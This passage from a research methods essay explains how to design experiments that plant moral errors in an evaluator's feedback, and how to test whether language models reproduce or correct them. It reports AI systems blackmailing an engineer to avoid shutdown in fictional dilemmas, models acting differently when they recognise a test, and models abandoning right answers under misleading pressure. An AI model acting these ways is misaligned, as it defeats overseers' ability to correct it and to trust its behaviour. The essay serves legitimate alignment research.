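One explanation is that the model takes on an edgy character. Someone who brings up excrement in answer to an ordinary question may enjoy provoking people, and such a person is more likely to give other bad answers. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes, with an added instruction that it was a malicious, evil assistant. When they removed the instruction after training, the model gave far fewer misaligned answers than one trained without it. They suggest that the instruction already explained the malice the data seemed to imply, so training changed the model's general character less.

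*Profanity causes emergent misalignment* (2025) also fits this explanation. A small Llama model trained on accurate answers full of swearing behaved like a foul-mouthed person, but seldom like a villain. The AI grader marked harmless answers down for their language, even when instructed to ignore it. Some of the misalignment that researchers measure after training on offensive data may therefore come from the grader penalizing harmless language.

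Another possibility is that any sufficiently unusual data causes the problem, perhaps because models represent normal and aligned behaviour in overlapping ways. Bostock noticed that the original model gave the scatological answers a much lower probability than the control answers. The starting loss was about 6 nats for the scatological answers and 3 for the controls. Training brought both down to about 1, so it had to change the model more in the scatological case.

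A follow-up suggests that the unusualness of the training data does not by itself explain the harmful answers. *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025) describes rewriting the scatological answers in the style of meditative traditions that deny any division between self and world. The model's initial loss on the rewritten answers was even higher, about 7 nats, but training on them caused fewer harmful answers. A commenter objected that the model had probably learned the mystical style and not the scatology. That objection weakens any conclusion about scatology, but very unusual data still caused less harm. If the model learned a serene character, that would also explain why it answered that power is an illusion when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

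Further training could also weaken a model's safety training without giving it a new character. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* describes such a model as losing its inhibitions and reverting towards plain text prediction. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes that misalignment after narrow training may be hard to distinguish from forgetting, and cites earlier evidence that even benign examples can weaken alignment somewhat. Forgetting does not easily explain why training on popular tastes had less effect than training on unpopular ones, unless unusual answers weaken safety training faster.

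In later papers, Gupta and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results whether the cause is a change of character, weakened safety training or lost ability, and Domingues and colleagues describe the cause as contested. The Domingues collection includes both harmless datasets, but neither is among the thirteen used to compare models.

A planted taboo could also cause spillover because it conflicts with what the model represents as true, as seemed to happen with the false news events that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught their models. Such a conflict can't explain Bostock's result, since the scatological answers were true, but a model trained to condemn the nurse may still represent the act as harmless. Filtering the data probably wouldn't reveal this risk. A standard safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset from Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, compared with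 at least 76% of openly harmful advice.

### Controls for a planted taboo

To separate the effect of condemnation from the effect of a strange rule, the experimenter can train another copy of the model on verdicts from an evaluator who calls nurses with an even number of coins "admirable". This rule is just as strange and uses the same cue, but the evaluator condemns nobody. The experimenter should check that the model's starting loss is similar on both sets of verdicts. If both copies later give more harmful answers to unrelated questions, condemning a harmless act is probably not the cause. If both also refuse fewer dangerous requests, weakened safety training becomes a more likely explanation.

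Varying the evaluator's tone would test the edgy-character explanation. A reader of Woodruff's note suggested having a model express unpopular tastes sheepishly, since an embarrassed person is less likely to be trying to provoke. In the clinic, one evaluator could condemn the nurse scornfully and another apologetically. Both would apply the same rule, so a difference in spillover would come from the character that their verdicts suggest.

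If no spillover appears, the experimenter needs to know whether the training method could have produced any in that model. On a scale where 1 is the worst possible result, Domingues and colleagues found average increases in misaligned behaviour ranging from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. They suspect that their training method changed too little of the Qwen model to have much effect. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did misalign the closely related Qwen3.6-27B, using wrong mathematics answers. An experimenter should therefore train a copy of the same model on bad medical advice, using the same method. If that causes no broad misalignment either, the absence of spillover from the taboo is little evidence about taboos.

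## Choosing a set of errors and reading the results

Each kind of error suits a different question. No published experiment has compared all four, so the ratings below are judgments based on separate lines of evidence. The spillover ratings are the least certain.

| | Inconsistency | Reversed welfare judgment | Group bias | Taboo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Error confidence** | Very high that one verdict in a pair is wrong, but not which | Very high for severe human pain when all else is equal | High if needs and conduct are equal and the nurse has no ties to either patient | Fairly high for an invented taboo, low for a real one |
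| **Ease of learning** | Easy with a cue phrase, impossible if scattered at random | Easy if the text states each patient's pain plainly | Easy, because the text names the group | Easy once the model can recognise the cue |
| **Strength of the model's earlier verdict** | Strong for clear acts, though wording already sways models | Very strong | Strong for real groups, weaker for invented ones | None on an invented rule |
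| **Risk of spillover** | Probably low | Probably the highest | Unknown | Probably low, but not zero |
| **Question it answers best** | Can wording override a model's judgment of an act? | How much feedback does it take to overturn a firm judgment? | Does a model adopt a prejudice or only predict it? | Will a model call a harmless act wrong because an evaluator does? |

The more confident researchers are that a planted moral judgment is wrong, the more strongly the model tends to have rejected that judgment before it was planted. The errors researchers are surest of are therefore also the ones a model can most easily correct from memory.

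Bias against an invented group, such as the Norvians, is the best compromise. A model can't have read anything about the group, but it can work out the clean verdict from the principle that equal pain matters equally.

### Starting from the question

An experimenter can choose errors in five steps.

1. **Write down the question and what each result would mean.** Suppose the question is whether a model will moralise on an evaluator's word. If it condemns nurses who carry an even number of coins, the answer is yes. If it approves of them, the answer is no, provided it has learned the cue.
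2. **Pick the kind of error that answers the question best.** Here that is an invented taboo.
3. **Write the best objection to the result.** A critic could say that the model took the taboo for a clinic rule, so it never made a moral judgment.
4. **Add a second kind of error that escapes the objection.** Nobody would mistake a preference for treating milder pain for a rule about coins, so a reversed welfare judgment would help.
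5. **Test the untrained model.** It should give the clean verdict on most of the cases, and a copy should be able to learn to recognise the cue. If not, the experimenter needs different cases.

The second kind of error matters because a single result usually has several possible explanations. If a model corrects a reversed welfare judgment, it may have judged the cases well, remembered what people say about pain, or learned almost nothing from the feedback. Its response to an invented taboo helps narrow down these explanations.

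| Reversed welfare judgment | Invented taboo | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects | Reproduces | The model resists feedback only where it already had a firm verdict |
| Corrects | Corrects | The model judges both kinds of case well, or it learned little from the feedback |
| Reproduces | Reproduces | The model follows the evaluator |
| Reproduces | Corrects | The model probably failed to learn the taboo's cue |

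Each kind of error needs its own copy of the model. If one copy received all the errors, a broad change caused by the reversed welfare judgments could alter its verdicts on Norvians too.

### A worked design

An illustrative design has six arms, each with a different version of the feedback. One has only clean verdicts, one has random errors, and each of the other four has one kind of planted error. Every arm uses the same 10,000 cases, so only the verdicts differ.

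| Cases | Number | Arm in which the evaluator gets them wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable acts described with the phrase "leaving B without one" | 1,000 | Inconsistency |
| A nurse treats severe pain before mild pain on a Tuesday | 1,000 | Reversed welfare judgment |
| A nurse treats a Norvian who is in more pain | 1,000 | Group bias |
| A nurse with an even number of coins gives a dose | 1,000 | Taboo |
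| Similar cases without these features | 4,000 | None |
| Cases about other matters, such as theft and promises | 2,000 | None |

In each of the four planted-error arms, 10% of the verdicts are wrong. In the random arm, the experimenter picks 1,000 of the 10,000 verdicts at random and reverses them, drawing a new set for each training run.

All four planted errors are judgments that an acceptable act is wrong, so a model could appear to reproduce them just by becoming harsher in general. The 4,000 similar cases help prevent this, and researchers can check for it with new cases of the same kind. If a model in the taboo arm also condemns nurses with an odd number of coins, it has not learned the taboo.

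### How many test cases

Suppose the experimenter wants to tell a correction rate of 50% from one of 60%. *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives a formula for the number of cases needed in each arm:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The number 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The number 0.842 sets the power at 80%, which means that the experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With rates of 0.5 and 0.6:

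n = [1.96 × √0.495 + 0.842 × √0.49]² / 0.1² ≈ 388

The experimenter therefore needs about 390 test cases per arm. Telling 50% from 55% would take about 1,570, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

Six arms allow 15 pairwise comparisons, which raises the number of cases needed per arm because each comparison could produce a false alarm. If the 15 comparisons were independent and each had a 5% risk, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 54%. Comparisons that share an arm are not independent, but the risk is still large. The software library in *evalci* (2026) can correct for this with Holm's procedure, applied to every comparison and not only to those the researcher wants to report. The smallest of the 15 p-values must be below 0.05/15, the next below 0.05/14, and so on until one fails. A comparison that has to pass the strictest threshold needs about 700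 cases per arm.

The experimenter also needs more test cases if some of them are related. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns that treating related questions as independent makes results look too precise. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by assuming independence. Two wordings of the same act are also related. If a model's scores on them have a correlation of 0.5, the experimenter needs 1.5 times as many cases, or about 585.

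Giving every arm the same test cases makes comparisons between the models more precise. Some cases are harder than others for every model, and comparing the models case by case removes that variation. By Miller's formula, if two models' scores are equally precise and have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them case by case halves the variance of the difference between them.

### Why one training run is not enough

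With 390 cases, an experimenter can tell two particular trained models apart, but can't conclude from this alone that the two kinds of feedback have different effects. Training the same model twice on the same data gives different results, partly because the order of the cases varies at random. Three of the 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code became significantly misaligned in only one of their two runs, so a single run of each could have given either result.

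*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a network simulation that sends a million packets of data in one run. Treating each packet as a separate experimental unit would be a mistake, because the researcher has observed one unit a million times. In a planted-error experiment, the unit is the training run.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate the two sources of variation. If each arm has n runs, then

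variance of the difference between two arms = 2(σ² + v) / n

where σ² is the variance between runs and v is the variance that comes from the choice of test cases. Adding test cases reduces only v.

Suppose correction rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and using 390 test cases adds another 2.5 points of noise. The standard error of the difference between two arms is then:

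| Runs per arm | Test cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | 7.9 points |
| 1 | 3,900 | 7.2 points |
| 6 | 390 | 3.2 points |

Using ten times as many test cases barely helps. Six runs per arm give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, so the whole design needs 36 runs. This estimate includes all the noise from test cases, although some of it cancels when the arms share the same cases. A short pilot can show whether 5 points is realistic for the variation between runs.

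Showing that two arms do not differ is harder. Suppose the taboo arm and the clean arm have the same average spillover over six runs each, with the same variation as above. The 90% confidence interval for the difference would still run from about −6 to +6 points, so the taboo could have raised spillover by 5 points. Knopov and Shvai recommend choosing, before the experiment, the largest difference that would not matter, and claiming equivalence only if the whole interval falls within it. For one published comparison of two training methods, they estimate that two runs per method gave about a 3% chance of passing such a test. Even if the methods were identical, an 80% chance would have required about 12 runs each.

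To learn whether a result depends on the particular cases, the experimenter needs a second set, perhaps about lifeguards instead of nurses. More runs on the same cases can't show this.

### Why equal error rates are not equal doses

The four planted-error arms and the random arm each contain 1,000 wrong verdicts, but models will not learn these errors equally well. The evaluator condemns all 1,000 nurses with an even number of coins in the taboo arm, but only about 100 of them in the random arm, where approval is still the best prediction. Krestnikov's largest model likewise favored correct answers over random errors, but not over errors that followed a single false rule.

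The student matters as well as the error. Li and Cai point out that the best supervisor for one student may not be the best for another.

What a model learned earlier can also affect the results. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that a model's internal activity on a test question, measured before any flawed training, helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave. Models then given identical training could adopt different values, depending on which specification they had been trained on.

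Comparing the four kinds of error only at 10% is therefore misleading. It is better to repeat each arm with different numbers of planted verdicts and find how many make the model reproduce the error in half of new cases. That number might be 150 for the taboo, 400 for the group bias and 2,500 for the reversed welfare judgment. At 1,000 planted verdicts, such a model would mostly reproduce the first two errors and correct the third. An experimenter who tested only that number might conclude that the model handles welfare errors in a fundamentally different way, when it only needs more planted verdicts to learn them.

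Clean verdicts also affect the size of the effect. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen an effect tied to a cue instead of diluting it. Clean data that closely resembled the marked cases strengthened it most, and unrelated data strengthened it only weakly or not at all.

The evidence comes mostly from two small language models, and none of the experiments involved moral verdicts. But it gives a reason to keep the clean cases identical across arms. If the taboo arm had 1,000 closely matched clean cases and the group-bias arm had none, the model might learn the taboo better for that reason alone. The finding also means a dataset can look harmless when someone trains a model on it alone, yet have a strong effect in a larger mixture. The experimenter should therefore run safety tests on models trained on the full mixture.

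### Other explanations for a clean verdict

When a trained model gives few planted verdicts, correction is only one possibility. The table lists five rival explanations and a control for each.

| Rival explanation | What happened | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | The model repeated a verdict it had learned before the experiment | Plant an error about an invented group or rule, and use invented words for the verdicts |
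| Refusal | The model gave no verdict, and the experimenter counted this as correction | Count planted verdicts, clean verdicts and refusals separately, and compare each with the clean arm |
| Underfitting | The model never learned the error | Test it on the training cases, and check that it can recognise the cue |
| Overtraining | The model memorised the planted verdicts one by one, so they did not affect new cases | Test saved copies from several points in training |
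| Recognition of a test | The model gave the answer it expected a tester to want | Put the same choice inside an ordinary task |

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) kept ambiguous answers in the total when measuring how often models expressed a false belief that training had implanted. This rule is useful for answers that fit no category. Suppose a model gives 100 planted verdicts, 100 clean verdicts and 200 refusals. Its correction rate is 25% with refusals included. Dropping them would raise the rate to 50%, although the model would have corrected no more errors.

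Underfitting and overtraining need opposite remedies, so the experimenter needs to compare the model's verdicts on training cases with its verdicts on new ones. If it gives the clean verdict on both, it has not learned the error. If it gives the planted verdict on 98% of the training cases but only 10% of new ones, it has probably memorised exceptions. The experimenter can test earlier copies of the model to see whether it once applied the error more widely. Spillover may appear only late in training, so the experimenter should compare each saved copy with one trained on clean data for the same number of steps, as Schreiber and Goldstein did.

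Test recognition is the hardest of the five to rule out. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested. But recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models' behaviour changed little when they said they were being tested, and evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

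An experimenter can hide the moral question in a routine request, such as asking the model to schedule a nurse's visits to six patients, one of them Norvian. If the model treats Norvians fairly when asked for a verdict but puts them last in the schedule, its verdicts are poor evidence that the error has been corrected. With an open model, the experimenter can also adjust the internal activity linked to recognising tests. One group of researchers trained a model to behave differently under test, then made this kind of adjustment, and the model behaved as it did with real users.

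Finally, the planted verdict may have been right, so the experimenter should report the guaranteed share of real corrections, d + q − 1, alongside the raw rate.

### Asking two questions

A model trained on an evaluator's verdicts may treat any request for a verdict as a request to predict the evaluator's verdict. The experimenter can avoid this ambiguity by asking separately, for each new case, what the evaluator would say and whether the act is wrong.

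| What would the evaluator say? | Is it wrong? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | No | The model learned the error but still gives the clean verdict |
| Wrong | Yes | The model adopted the error, or is still predicting the evaluator |
| Acceptable | No | The model did not learn the error |
| Acceptable | Yes | The model learned the verdict without linking it to the evaluator, or is guessing |

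Suppose two models each call the act acceptable in 60 of 100 cases about Norvians. The first correctly predicts that the evaluator would condemn the nurse in 55 of those 60 cases, while the second predicts this in only 5. Their correction rates are the same, but the first model has learned to predict the bias and departs from it, while the second has mostly not learned to predict it.

A fully capable learner would also predict the evaluator's mistakes, so the test is whether the model answers differently when asked about the act itself rather than the evaluator's judgment of it.

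The wording of the second question can affect the result. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. The models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. An experimenter should therefore ask the second question in several ways. It should also be asked in a separate conversation from the first, so that one answer doesn't influence the other.

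It also helps to test whether the model keeps its answer when the question takes a different form or someone argues against it. The tests in *Shallow Beliefs* include multiple-choice questions, open questions, practical tasks that depend on the belief, and debates in which the model faces pressure to change its mind. The researchers score the model's final position in the debate. In the clinic, the experimenter could ask the model to write guidance for new nurses, then argue with it about that guidance.

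### Yielding to right and wrong pressure

A model that resists wrong feedback may also resist correct feedback, so the experimenter has to test it with both.

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* does this with prompts instead of training. The researchers asked nine models factual and moral questions with two possible answers. They then asked again, adding a note that experts or most people favored one of the answers. The note gave no reasons. They measured how selectively each model responded with this ratio:

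A = (share of wrong answers corrected after a helpful note) / (share of right answers abandoned after a misleading note)

A value above 1 means that the model yields more readily to correct pressure than to incorrect pressure. A value near 1 means that it yields about equally to both, which the researchers call directional blindness. The results for the most strongly worded notes are below.

| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Average A |
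|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 40.2% | 31.8% | 1.58 |
| Moral questions | 36.8% | 37.1% | 1.04 |

(The last column averages each model's own ratio, so it differs from the ratio of the two percentages.)

Prompting changed how often models yielded on moral questions, but had little effect on whether they yielded more to good corrections or to misleading notes. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning first raised both rates to about 51%. Telling models to judge independently of outside opinion lowered both to about 17%. An experimenter who measured only resistance to misleading notes would have called the lower rates an improvement, although the models also rejected more good corrections.

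A serious weakness of the study is that, before any note, the models' moral answers matched the ETHICS labels only 50.3% of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the labels, "helpful" and "misleading" notes differ only in name, and A should be close to 1 even for a model with good moral judgment. GPT-4o scored 48.6%, yet the much older GPT-3 got 92.5% of short ETHICS cases right in tests by Albrecht and colleagues. That suggests a problem with how the new study adapted the questions, though it also covered other parts of ETHICS. The tested models are also well behind those of late 2026.

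The method is still useful for planted errors. The six arms in the worked design measure how readily wrong feedback overturns the model's right verdicts, and a seventh would measure how readily right feedback corrects its wrong ones. For this arm, the experimenter would find cases that the untrained model judges wrongly and train it on the clean verdicts, with the same number of examples and equally recognisable cues as in the other arms.

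Suppose planted verdicts about Norvians overturn 60% of the model's right verdicts on new cases. If clean feedback in the mirror-image arm corrects 63% of its wrong verdicts, A is 1.05, and the model is probably just following the evaluator. If clean feedback corrects 90%, A is 1.5, and the model is more responsive to correct feedback. But the model might also have held its wrong verdicts less firmly, so the experimenter should compare cases on which it was equally confident before training.

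If the untrained model makes too few mistakes, the experimenter can first train a copy to hold the coin taboo and then give it clean verdicts. This is a weaker test, because the copy may return to its original verdict more easily than it would learn a new one.

### Near and distant test cases

A model can improve on a test without improving much elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues found this when they tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, in which an AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned openly about ethics, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data. But training on cases close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour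 in separate automated audits.

They then tried examples in which the model advises a user on an ethical dilemma. These looked much less like the test, because the user rather than the model faced the dilemma. Yet 3 million tokens (word fragments) of advice worked as well on the original test as 85 million tokens of the closer examples, and the model also did better on an audit. When they left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

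A planted-error experiment therefore needs test cases at several distances from the training data. Suppose two models learned from an evaluator biased against Norvians, and the control model gives the clean verdict at least 95% of the time on every test.

| Test | Clean verdicts, model 1 | Clean verdicts, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse chooses between a Norvian and another patient | 85% | 30% |
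| A lifeguard chooses between a Norvian and another swimmer | 50% | 75% |
| The model writes rules for a hospital waiting list | 35% | 93% |

Model 1 looks better on the nearest test, possibly because its developer had already trained it on fair treatment in clinics, but its bias appears elsewhere. Model 2 reproduces the error in clinics but hardly anywhere else, so it has probably learned a habit specific to clinics. An experimenter who tested only clinic cases would wrongly rank Model 1 above Model 2.

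The results from *Teaching Claude Why* also suggest that explanations affect how broadly a model generalizes a lesson. An evaluator who argues that Norvians feel less pain might instill a broader bias than one who only labels the nurse's act "wrong". The verdicts should therefore come with explanations in every arm or in none.
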